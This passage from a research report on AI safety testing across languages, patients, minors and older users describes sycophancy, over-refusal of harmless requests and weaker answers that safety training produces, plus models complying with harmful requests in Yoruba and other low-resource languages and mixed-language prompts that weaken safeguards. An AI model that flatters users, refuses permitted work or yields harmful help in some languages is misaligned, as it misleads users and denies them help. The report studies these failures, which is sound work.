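| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
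| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |

These figures are for literal translations. Versions that native speakers had rewritten for local culture gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the low shares.

An earlier study, *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), seems to contradict this. It reports that models use much the same refusal direction in every safety-trained language. But it also found Yoruba largely unprotected, with Llama 3.1 8B complying with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Both results could be right if protection carries over well between major languages but not to Twi or Hausa. However, the internal measurements can't establish how often users receive harmful answers, because a model might refuse in Hausa through a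 different internal mechanism.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, shows a similar pattern. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages on 33 topics. They gave each model a user's opinion and two prewritten replies, one that agreed and one that declined or disagreed, and recorded which reply had the higher probability per token under the model. The models don't have to write anything, so even a model that writes poor Lao can be tested in Lao.

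The models favoured the agreeing reply more often in five languages that were almost absent from their training as assistants, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao, than in high-resource languages. The gap ranged from 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 36 for Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5, it was 18 points on neutral topics such as entertainment and 20 on topics such as illegal activities and drug use.

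Sarvam-M had no such gap in the 14 low-resource languages that Shah and colleagues tested, which included Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. So a good result in Hindi is weak evidence about Burmese, even though both have less digital text than English. Shah and colleagues also found that sycophancy was higher in languages where a model splits words into more pieces. A developer can count these pieces at almost no cost to make a first guess about which languages to check.

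The forced choice has drawbacks too. It shows which of two fixed replies a model picks, not the answer a user would receive, and the model may pick one Lao sentence because its wording is more familiar.

### Excessive refusal and weaker answers

Safety training can also make a model less useful, and the loss may be greater in some languages than in others. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, compared four open models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been disabled. They used harmless questions that sound risky, in English and five other languages. They measured the loss in each language as the share of questions on which an automated grader rated the copy's answer more helpful than the original model's.

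In most cases, safety training had greater drawbacks in other languages than in English, and many of those languages also gained less protection from it. Chinese gained nearly as much protection as English, but the drawbacks were still greater in most models. Qwen3 had small drawbacks in some languages, apparently because its safeguards rarely activated in them.

On two of the three question sets, refusals explained little of the loss in helpfulness. The models answered, but with fewer practical steps and less detail. If a Korean speaker asks how to store bleach safely and gets a vague paragraph, a test that counts only refusals will record a success.

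Other studies disagree about whether refusals themselves vary by language:

| Study | Languages | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) | 24 official EU languages | No evidence that five models refused harmless requests more often in languages with less text |
| *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) | English and 11 others | One model wrongly refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and 13.0% to 23.7% in the others |
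| *HealMed* (2026) | Nine, including Swahili and Zulu | GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu; GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% across all nine languages |

The results differ partly because *HealMed* used ordinary medical questions, while the 11-language study used requests chosen to resemble harmful ones. Outright refusal by a recent model is therefore probably a small problem for most patients.

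A test should still report the two kinds of error separately. The 11-language study also found a model that refused 94% of harmful requests in English but 74% in Turkish. A score that combined both kinds of error would hide that one model had become too permissive and another too cautious. Neuwinger and colleagues describe a third pattern, in which a small open model from OpenAI almost never gave harmful help but refused many harmless requests in every language.

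### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different generations of models. Oppong, Shah, Yoon and their colleagues used open models, many of them small or from 2024 and 2025. The 61 configurations came from commercial models, mainly the cheaper versions. The two models with perfect scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* were newer and more expensive. A developer in late 2026 would probably see smaller gaps in major languages than most of these studies found, but none of the studies tested a 2026 flagship model in Twi or Lao.

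Translation errors can create false safety gaps between languages. The item with the largest gap in the 61-configuration study was a request for instructions on hot-wiring a car. The Bengali version was about warming one up, and only 43% of the models' answers to it counted as safe. Native speakers found noticeable problems in 11% of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali items they checked. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in gaps overall, so mistranslation mostly produces a few extreme results. But in a sample of 30 items, one extreme result could make models look unsafe in a language. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* had a similar problem in Latvian, where two of the 19 "harmful" requests that a model accepted had become harmless in translation.

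Garbled answers cause larger disagreements between scoring methods. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that three scoring methods counted 96%, 63% and 3% of the same tests in low-resource languages as harmful, partly because many answers merely translated the request. Such disagreement may help explain why Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of Yoruba requests in one study but gave unsafe answers to no more than 11% in another, although the requests also differed. *AfriGuard* compared two automated refusal detectors on the same answers in African languages, and one found more refusals, possibly because it could process longer texts without cutting them off.

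A model can also look safer than it is because it doesn't understand harmful requests. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that GPT-4o mini's refusal rate was 46 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but that little measured harm followed, often because the model hadn't understood the request. The study recommends reporting comprehension alongside refusals. This would help distinguish models that don't understand the request from models like Gemini 2.0 Flash, which understood Yoruba well and was still hard to misuse.

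Some harms have no English equivalent. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites a case in which an open model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people. Some English test items also don't fit other languages and cultures. In the 61-configuration study, native speakers examined 30 well-translated items with extreme gaps and found cultural or conceptual mismatches in 12, such as references to the FBI or US Social Security numbers.

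Tests of general knowledge suggest how much translated questions can miss. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) ranked 29 models on tests written in Swedish and on translated tests. The rankings agreed closely for Swedish school exams, with a correlation of 0.89, but only moderately for facts about Sweden, at 0.51. These results may not carry over to safety tests, but safety questions about local medicines or insults seem closer to facts about Sweden than to school exam questions.

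### Sampling lightly and testing deeply

Safety results in some languages partly predict results in others, which strengthens the case for screening many languages with small samples. A developer can forecast each language's results from those in other languages, then run full tests only where the sample contradicts the forecast.

Developers and researchers already test languages with small samples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a test of 9,330 questions across 50 languages, or about 187 per language, and labels languages that score below 60 as high-risk. *MSTS* (2025), a safety test that combines text and images, halved its prompts from 400 to 200 per language because more annotation was too expensive. Neither test automatically led to a deeper one when a result was poor.

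A developer could put three kinds of item in each language's sample:

- 100 harmful requests translated from English, to see whether protection carries over
- 100 harmless requests translated from English, to detect excessive refusal
- 30 items that native speakers write about local products, laws and insults

The sample costs $4,350 per language, at $15 for reviewing a translated item and $45 for a new one, or about 2% of the price of a full test. The developer should run each item several times, because answers in the 61-configuration study varied more in low-resource languages. Native speakers should also record whether the model understood the request.

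Suppose the developer expects a failure rate of 2% on the harmful requests, based on its earlier results, and orders a full test if it sees five or more failures in 100.

| True failure rate | Chance that the sample leads to a full test |
|---|---|
| 2%, as predicted | 5% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 10% | 98% |

With 39 languages, about two would get a full test through bad luck alone. Before paying for a full test, the developer should have someone reread the failed items for mistranslations, which cost a few dollars each to fix.

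If eight languages need full tests, writing and review cost about $2 million in total: $202,500 for English, $170,000 for the samples and $1.62 million for the eight. That is a quarter of the $8.1 million for testing all 40 languages in full.

Light sampling saves much less if the developer trusts automated tests. Having three people grade one answer to each of the 230 items would raise the cost of a light sample to $7,800, while an automated test of 15 cells with human checks costs $10,770. Light sampling is therefore most useful where automated graders are least reliable, often in the same low-resource languages where English results are a poor guide to safety.

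The design would miss several kinds of failure. Each of its 15 cells has only about seven harmful requests, so it would usually raise no alarm if the model failed on 20% of harmful requests from Swahili-speaking teenagers and 2% of the rest. The 30 local items might not include the toxic product that matters for Hausa speakers. Each sample message also uses only one language, although many people in Africa and Asia mix two or more in a message. Lemofouet and colleagues report that mixing languages can weaken safeguards considerably.

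Checking only whether a model does worse in other languages than in English can also miss a model that is unsafe in all of them. Grok's 12.3% failure rate in Bengali would look good next to its 22.0% in English, but it still means about one answer in eight is unsafe. The developer therefore needs a fixed limit on failure rates as well as a comparison with English.

A new model also needs a new sample. Predictions in the 61-configuration study were less accurate for a model family the team had left out than for a left-out language. Reusing the same items avoids the cost of writing new ones, but people would have to grade the new model's answers, which would cost about $135,000 for 39 languages.

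## Whether general tests protect patients, young people and other groups

Each coverage cell specifies a field and an age group as well as a language. A model could be as safe in Swahili as in English and still give bad medical advice in both, or answer a 15-year-old as if she were an adult. If a good general score guaranteed safety in every field and for every age group, the widest grid in the worked example would shrink from 1,600 cells to 40, one per language, and the cost of writing its tests would fall from $21.6 million to $540,000.

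But general tests often don't measure the failures that matter in a specialised field. AILuminate, for instance, passes a health answer that contains a suitable disclaimer, even if the dose it gives is wrong. A developer needs a medical benchmark to catch that error.

### HealthBench and its successors

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known test of this kind, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped to build it. The physicians covered 49 languages and 26 specialties, but this doesn't show how many test items are in each language. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, some generated by models and others produced by people trying to make models fail, and 48,562 criteria for grading the answers, about ten per conversation. At the $125 assumed earlier for an item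 that doctors write and check, 5,000 items would cost $625,000.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation, give the scoring rule for each conversation:

*Score = points for the criteria that the answer meets ÷ the most points it could earn*

An answer gains points for useful content and loses them for errors and safety risks. An automated grader decides which criteria the answer meets. The average score measures the quality of a model's advice but does not reliably show how often the advice is dangerous. A model that scores 60% in every conversation has the same average as one that scores 70% in nine conversations and −30% in the tenth.

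OpenAI has since published HealthBench Professional, which tests models' answers to clinicians. *MDIA* (2026) reports that 15,079 initial conversations were reduced to 525 test cases, drawn from physicians in 50 countries and 26 specialties. It also warns that a company that sells models may have a conflict of interest when it issues the benchmark.

This shift towards clinicians has left patients less well covered. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that audits medical benchmarks, started with 388 candidates and kept four, including HealthBench Professional. It dropped the original HealthBench because it didn't distinguish well enough between the eight models the project tried. Such a test can still reveal that all the models give patients bad advice. None of the remaining benchmarks, including a private one the project wrote itself, is mainly about helping patients and the public. The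 project could identify a country for 338 of the 1,034 tasks, and 318 of those were set in the United States.

Its results also show that a model's overall rank can be a poor guide for a buyer interested in one field. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 are next to each other in the overall ranking, but they scored 30.0 and 62.1 out of 100 on the psychiatry cases in HealthBench Professional. Among the ten best models, the median score was 60.6 in obstetrics and gynaecology and 49.9 in paediatrics. Some fields may have harder questions, and 525 cases leave few for each specialty. Still, a clinic for teenagers with depression would have little reason to treat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Grok 4.7 as equals.

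A medical test written for one country can also be unsuitable for another. Hisada and colleagues compared a plain machine translation of 79 HealthBench conversations with a version that Japanese doctors had adapted. In a case about chest pain, originally from Brazil, the translated criteria required the model to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers from 18 models did so. Under the adapted criteria, 48 of the 54 passed because they told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The models' overall ranking hardly changed, so a developer looking only at the ranking wouldn't have noticed the problem.

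More than a third of the faults the team corrected came from HealthBench itself. In one case, advice to stop a medicine earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another.

### Independent tests of health assistants

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, on January 7, 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported the first independent test 47 days later. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with one version that gave only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as laboratory results. The team also varied the patient's race and sex, remarks by family or friends, and barriers such as a lack of insurance, and collected 960 answers in total. In each answer, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of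 urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department at once. News reports mostly led with this figure, but the 64 responses covered only asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses.

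The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but it is good evidence of a serious weakness in conditions that become dangerous as they develop. A test built from textbook emergencies would not have revealed this weakness. The advice also shifted in 13% of borderline cases when the scenario included a relative or friend playing down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise.

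Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked for a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results. In an additional set of scenarios, it appeared for only 4 of 14 versions. A developer could pass a test of plain messages about suicide without discovering that irrelevant blood results can keep the banner from appearing.

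Medical Economics reports that an OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the research but said that people use ChatGPT Health in longer conversations, in which they can answer follow-up questions. The spokesperson also said that only a limited number of people had access and that OpenAI was still improving the service before a wider release. Healthcare Brew (2026) adds that OpenAI had described the service as not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

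*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for OpenAI's objection to the format. The researchers, who did not have access to ChatGPT Health, gave the same 60 cases to six other models. They kept the medical facts of each case the same and changed how the patient described them or how the model had to answer.

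| Format | Advice in the acceptable range, all cases | Emergencies rated as less urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| A patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| A patient's own style, one-letter answer | 84.4% | 21% |

The measured rate of missed emergencies tripled when models could answer freely. But every free answer counted as a miss told the patient to see a doctor the same day, which the graders had to record as "within 24 to 48 hours". Many also told the patient what to check and when to go to hospital. In an earlier experiment by the same team, on a different asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right multiple-choice letter in none of 25 attempts but gave the right advice in all 25 free answers.

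A test of short, forced answers can exaggerate or understate the danger. HealthBench has a related limitation because it grades only the model's next reply in a conversation that someone else has already written. Longer conversations with real people don't necessarily help. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%.

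In other tests, error rates differed a lot between models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are based on 50 responses per model, so the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be from about 2% to 19%. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) cites NOHARM, a physician-led benchmark in which 8.9% to 24.5% of answers could have caused severe harm, depending on the model. NOHARM's 100 cases come from doctors consulting specialists, so the rates may not apply to patients' everyday questions.

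The outside test of ChatGPT Health came after the launch but before most people could use it. OpenAI opened it to adults across the United States on July 23, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), five months after Ramaswamy and colleagues published their results. That left OpenAI time to fix the failures they found, although their results can't show whether the July version is safer. Ordinary ChatGPT had no such interval, because more than 40 million people a day were already asking it about health, OPB reports.

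Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists children's care, medication safety, and languages other than English as areas the team wants to study next. A question about painkillers from a Swahili-speaking teenager would involve all three of these gaps.

### Tests written for minors

An answer can pass a safety test designed for adults and still be wrong for a child. For example, accurate advice about fasting for weight loss may suit a healthy adult but could harm a 13-year-old with an eating disorder. *SproutBench* (2025) lists risks that tests for adults miss, including grooming, excessive reliance on AI and children copying dangerous pranks.

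Khoo, Chua and Shong (2025), of Singapore's Government Technology Agency, studied a chatbot in a middle school, including how students misused it. They then wrote *MinorBench*, a test of whether models refuse unsuitable requests from children. The results varied substantially across six models and also depended on the deployer's system prompt.

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2025), in *Safe-Child-LLM*, wrote separate tests for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, and found critical safety failures in well-known models. *SproutBench* puts the failure rates on that test at 30% to 40%. These results show that models with general safety training could still handle children's questions badly. But the rates come from early 2025 models and questions chosen to be difficult, so a parent can't use them to estimate how often a current chatbot will fail.

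Later tests include *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) and two others from this year that it cites, KORA and CareBench.

Tests for minors need to include questions that a model should answer as well as ones it should refuse. For example, a teenager who has already taken too many painkillers needs to be told to get medical help now. A doctor or youth worker needs to specify what a good answer contains.

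### Whether coverage followed the lawsuits

The tests for minors appeared while families were beginning to sue AI companies.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| February 2024 | A 14-year-old in Florida dies by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service that simulates fictional characters |
| October 2024 | His mother sues Character.AI and Google |
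| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | *MinorBench* appears, followed by *Safe-Child-LLM* in June and *SproutBench* in August |
| April 2025 | A 16-year-old in California dies by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | His parents sue OpenAI, which later denies responsibility |
| September 2025 | The US Federal Trade Commission orders seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots' effects on minors; OpenAI introduces parental controls |
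| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots; OpenAI adds emotional reliance to its standard safety tests |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended conversations |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages on ChatGPT; Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' lawsuits |

OpenAI introduced parental controls almost three years after releasing ChatGPT and about five weeks after the parents sued. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, it was testing six categories of answers to under-18s. The developer's allocation rule predicts this order, since a lawsuit raises the share of the harm that the developer expects to pay for.

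But events could have happened in the same order without any lawsuits. The deaths gave employees, journalists and regulators a reason to act, and the families' complaints made the details public. A system for estimating users' ages takes time to develop, so OpenAI may have started before the parents sued. And the academics and civil servants who wrote the early tests for minors were not at risk of being sued.

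OpenAI published HealthBench eight months before launching a health product, without facing a comparable series of lawsuits over medical advice. A developer can have a commercial reason to test, such as reassuring hospitals and patients, long before it has a legal one. The lawsuits involving teenagers probably led OpenAI to introduce protections for them sooner, but the dates can't show how many of those protections it would have introduced anyway.

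Comparing developers would be more informative. Public concern would be the better explanation if companies that had not been sued added tests for minors as quickly as those that had, while legal exposure would be the better explanation if only the sued companies added them. Anthropic's case doesn't settle the question because Claude.ai accepts only adults, so the company has not needed the same tests.

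### Older and disabled users

Older people matter less commercially than teenagers or working-age adults. Those aged 65 and over make only 2.7% of consumers' ChatGPT requests. American courts also often base part of the damages for a death on lost earnings, so a retired person's family may have less to claim.

Their medical needs still differ. A 78-year-old with weak kidneys who asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee needs a different answer from a healthy 30-year-old, and she may not think to mention her age or her kidneys. A good test would check whether the model asks. Current models seem weak at such tasks. Taking account of the user's situation was the lowest-scoring of five skills in *JHealthBench-L*, averaging 38% across 18 models.

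The established tests for older and disabled people mostly concern prejudice. BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions from 2022, checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes about age, disability and seven other characteristics. *AccessEval* (2025) compares how 21 models answer the same questions with and without a mention of a disability. Answers to the versions that mentioned a disability tended to contain more stereotypes and factual errors.

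That is a reason to test advice for disabled people directly, in the subjects where a mistake would hurt them. *InclusionMed* reports separate scores for paediatrics and five other specialties, but not for the care of older people. At the specialist price, a full cell of questions about medicines for people over 75 would cost $37,500. Any large developer could afford that, so incentives explain the lack of such a test better than cost does.

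### Why these tests cost more

Models can do much of the writing, but the work still needs specialists. For *JHealthBench-L*, a model drafted the Japanese criteria, and the doctors adopted its version of 81% of them and rewrote only 4%. But a specialist had to revise each case, and two other physicians had to check it. The doctors also made most of the changes that involved judgement, such as deleting a criterion or deciding how many points to deduct for a mistake. If the specialist spent an hour on a case and the other two physicians half an hour each, at $100 an hour, each case would cost $200, and adapting all 5,000 HealthBench conversations to one country would cost $1 million.

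Research with minors takes longer. In the United States, federally funded studies normally need approval from an ethics board, a parent's permission and the child's agreement. An ethics board is unlikely to let researchers ask a distressed 14-year-old to try to get harmful advice from a chatbot. Researchers can study past conversations, as Khoo and colleagues did in a school, but they have to protect the students' privacy. Some researchers have a model play the child instead, which costs little and puts nobody at risk. However, an imitation based on what adults write about children may miss what children actually type.

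Harm that builds up over weeks is the hardest to test for. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Even if the failure rate stays constant, a longer conversation is more likely to include a harmful reply. A model that gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 replies has a 0.5% chance of giving at least one in a five-reply conversation and an 18% chance in a 200-reply conversation.

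At 20 seconds per reply, grading one such conversation of 200 replies takes over an hour. Having three graders read 300 conversations costs $18,000 at $18 an hour, or $100,000 if the graders are clinicians at $100 an hour. The test would have to be even longer to detect a teenager gradually withdrawing from her friends, and each reply might look fine on its own.

### Whether deployers should do the testing

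Developers can reply that a general model serves everyone, and that the companies and public bodies that build services on it know their own users. A school knows its students' ages and what they study. It can also read its chatbot's conversations, subject to privacy rules, while the developer may have agreed not to. *MinorBench* suggests that deployers can use this knowledge to build a good test, and its results on system prompts suggest that they can reduce the failures they find.

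But Singapore's agency is an unusually capable deployer. A $37,500 test costs 9 cents per pupil for an agency serving 400,000 pupils and $75 per pupil for a school with 500. Hospitals are better placed than schools to run tests because they already employ doctors, though grading a chatbot takes those doctors away from patients. Commercial deployers can contribute too. Four of the eight people behind *JHealthBench-L* work for Ubie, a Japanese health technology company, and the team published its data for others to use.

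Running an existing test is affordable. In *InclusionMed*, a medical task cost an average of about 6 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.12 with Claude Fable 5.1, excluding grading. Running 300 tasks would cost about $19 with Luna and $1,240 with Fable. But a deployer first has to find a suitable test, and only 104 of the 388 medical benchmarks came with enough material for someone else to run them directly.

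Deployers also have limited power over the model. A school can instruct its chatbot to send questions about medicines to the school nurse, but it can't retrain the model to give the right dose. If the developer replaces the model over the summer, the school's test results from the spring may no longer apply. A physician can check how a new service handles its first patients, as in Utah's prescribing pilot, but few schools have anyone qualified to check a chatbot's first answers in the same way.

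Many of the people most at risk use a model directly from its developer, with no separate deployer. When a teenager opens ChatGPT on her own phone, or an adult uses its health service, OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer. For these users, only OpenAI has the conversations, the money and the ability to change the model. When a school or clinic is the deployer, its contract could require the developer to announce model changes in advance and to rerun the deployer's own test before each one.

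## Whether mandates and rewards lead to real testing

A contract, grant or law can require a developer to test its model in Hausa, but the test may still show very little. Legal duties to test AI models are too new to have much of a record, though there is other evidence. Researchers have inspected the safety datasets that developers could use. For more than two decades, the United States has used both rewards and orders to get drug companies to run trials in children. The EU makes large social media platforms report how many moderators they have for each language.

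### What lies behind a claim of coverage

In August, Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited resources in Hausa, Swahili and French, chosen to represent low, medium and high levels of resources. They included any resource that covered at least one of these languages and dealt with harmful content or attempts to get past a model's safeguards. They found candidates by following citations and running targeted searches, so they probably missed some.

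They assessed each language in a dataset separately, recording 31 details such as who wrote the items, how many there were, whether native speakers had checked them and whether anyone could download them. They compared each paper's claims with its tables and then with the files its team had released. One person graded each language's gaps as none, mild, moderate or severe, using written criteria.

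The audit gives its size as both 21 resources and 20 datasets. It contains 25 assessments: seven for Hausa, ten for Swahili and eight for French. Four resources appear under two languages, so there are 21 different resources. One of these is only a rerun of an existing set of questions on newer models, so there are 20 datasets. A developer could obtain at most 19 of them, because the public page for NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset, advertises 17,150 posts but provides no data.

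| Type of gap | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items translated or generated instead of written in the language | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Agreement between annotators low or unreported | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Data unreleased, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Kinds of harm missing | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Same text reused in several datasets | Mild | Severe | Mild |
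| Translation quality, where one team measured it in two languages | Partly below the team's own standard | Above the standard | Not measured |

A shortage of data explains only part of this pattern. Swahili has more datasets than French in the audit, but four of them draw on the same pool of social media posts. One has 101,014 items, all from three earlier collections. Because these datasets share sources, a model that does well on two of them has not passed two independent tests.

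The most worrying gap is in self-harm. None of the Hausa datasets has any items labelled as self-harm, even translated ones, and the only such items in Swahili are translations adapted to the local culture. A developer could run every available Hausa test and truthfully report that it had tested safety in Hausa, without asking any questions labelled as self-harm.

The audit's best evidence comes from UbuntuGuard, a test in ten African languages. UbuntuGuard used the same expert-written English questions, the same models to generate policies and conversations, and the same translation process for Hausa and Swahili. One native speaker per language checked 20 samples. Translations had to score at least 70 on an automatic measure of quality.

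| Material | Hausa | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 66.37 | 93.30 |
| Conversations | 93.31 | 96.99 |

The Hausa policies fell below the minimum, but the team released them anyway. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that such gaps can be measured and that dataset developers can fix them. The comparison supports the first claim better than the second, since nobody tried to fix the Hausa policies and measured the result. The automatic measure may also work less well in Hausa. The human check covered only 20 samples in each language, so even if all 20 were good, up to about 14% of the rest could be faulty.

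Funders could detect some failures without expert judgement. The paper for TukaBench, another test in African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the test's public release has 300, which a funder could discover by counting them.

The audit covers only three languages, and its severity grades are rough because nobody repeated the grading independently. But the missing files, the reused posts and the score of 66.37 don't depend on the grader's opinion, and they show that a dataset's list of languages is a poor guide to what it can test in each one.

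### Paying companies to study children

Children were once in a similar position to speakers of small languages. Historically, only about 20% of the drugs that American doctors prescribed for children had been tested in children and approved for them, according to *How young can children reliably and validly self-report*. Doctors can prescribe a drug for a child even if its maker has studied it only in adults, so a company could earn money from children's prescriptions without paying for a trial in children.

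Congress first used a reward to get drugs tested in children. Under a 1997 law, now part of the Best Pharmaceuticals for Children Act, a company that completes the paediatric studies requested by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets six more months of market exclusivity, during which generic copies stay off the market. The company can decline the request. If it completes the studies, it receives the reward whatever they find, so it has less reason to avoid a trial that might go badly.

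The reward led to many more studies. *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA* reports over 300 studies and 148 drug label changes between 1998 and May 2008. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) reports that 254 drugs earned the extra exclusivity from 2002 to 2023.

They also estimated that, for four cancer drugs, the trials cost companies an average of $39 million per drug, including the cost of capital, and the extra exclusivity brought in an average of $309 million.

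| Drug | Trials | Revenue from extra exclusivity | Approved for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruxolitinib | 2 | $741 million | No |
| Dasatinib | 5 | $389 million | Yes |
| Sunitinib | 2 | $65 million | No |
| Eribulin | 3 | $42 million | No |

Doctors also need to know when a drug doesn't help, so the trials of the three drugs without approval for children weren't necessarily wasted. But the reward depends on how well a drug sells, not on how much children need the study. Ruxolitinib earned almost 18 times as much as eribulin, with fewer trials. These figures cover only four cancer drugs and measure revenue, not profit. Still, a 2007 analysis described in *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation* also found that the programme overpaid for the best-selling drugs, while companies could lose money on others.

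A reward for AI testing would have the same fault if it grew with a developer's revenue. The largest developer would earn the most, even if it tested in French and ignored Hausa. A prize or a payment for each language could instead be based on the cost of the test and the number of people it would protect.

### Ordering companies to study children

The FDA also tried to make paediatric studies compulsory, but in 2002 a federal court ruled that it lacked the authority. Congress gave it that authority in 2003 with the Pediatric Research Equity Act. Companies must now do the studies when they seek approval for a new active ingredient, use, form, dosing schedule or way of taking a drug, unless the drug is officially designated as a treatment for a rare disease. The FDA can waive the studies if the disease mainly affects adults. It can also let the company sell the drug to adults first and finish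 the studies later, as *Policy strategies for inclusion of pregnant and lactating women in vaccine research* explains.

Companies finish many of these later studies late or not at all. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) followed 338 required studies of 166 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 due by the end of 2024, companies had finished 24.3% by the original deadline and 55.0% in total. Ten years after approval, they should have finished 92.0% of the studies but had finished only 59.5%.

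The studies that companies did finish often led to useful information. Of the 117 drugs with studies due, 64 had new paediatric information on their labels. Approvals for use in children took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label, while warnings that a drug was unsafe or ineffective in children took 8.3 years. The data don't show why the warnings took longer, but it may be because companies have less to gain from publishing bad news quickly.

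Coverage was also uneven across children's age groups. Adolescents were eligible for 79.3% of the studies and newborns for 18.3%. Equal shares wouldn't be expected, because some of the drugs treat conditions that newborns don't get. Still, a doctor who reads only that a company "tested in children" can't know whether it tested in newborns.

Weak enforcement probably contributed to the delays. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) examined 137 required studies of drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Of these, 65 fell behind schedule, and the FDA sent noncompliance letters about nine. Companies later completed two of the nine, but the other seven were still late a median of 4.1 years after the letter. The FDA could fine companies for failing to complete required studies in adults, but the law barred it from doing so for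 studies in children.

Congress removed this bar in February 2026. Karst (2026) explains in *The Dark Side of PREA* that the FDA must still send a letter, give the company 45 days to reply and decide that the company failed to show due diligence. It is too early to tell whether the threat of fines will speed up the studies. Karst also notes that a company might avoid the duty by getting its own drug approved again as a generic, because generics are exempt. Karst knows of no company that has done this, but a law on AI testing would need to prevent similar tricks, such as releasing an old model under a new name to reset a deadline.

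European experience suggests timing matters too. *Delays in completion and results reporting of clinical trials* found that companies had completed only 38% of required paediatric studies after a median of seven years. Studies due after a drug's approval for adults were 89% less likely to be complete than those due before it. The postponed studies may have been harder to run, so timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But a regulator has much less bargaining power once a company is selling its product.

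AI regulators usually start without that bargaining power because a developer, unlike a drug company, can launch its product without approval. Governments also have no market exclusivity to extend, as they do for drugs, because competitors can release rival AI models at any time. A government would have to offer some other reward, such as money or eligibility for public contracts.

Delays would do more damage in AI. A drug study that arrives six years late can still help children because the active ingredient stays the same, but by then hardly anyone would still use the AI model that a safety test described. Developers also have fewer excuses for delay. The paediatric studies were planned to take 5.6 years on average, partly because researchers have to find and follow sick children. Once someone has written an AI test, a developer can run it in days and have people grade the results in weeks.

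### Reporting moderators by language

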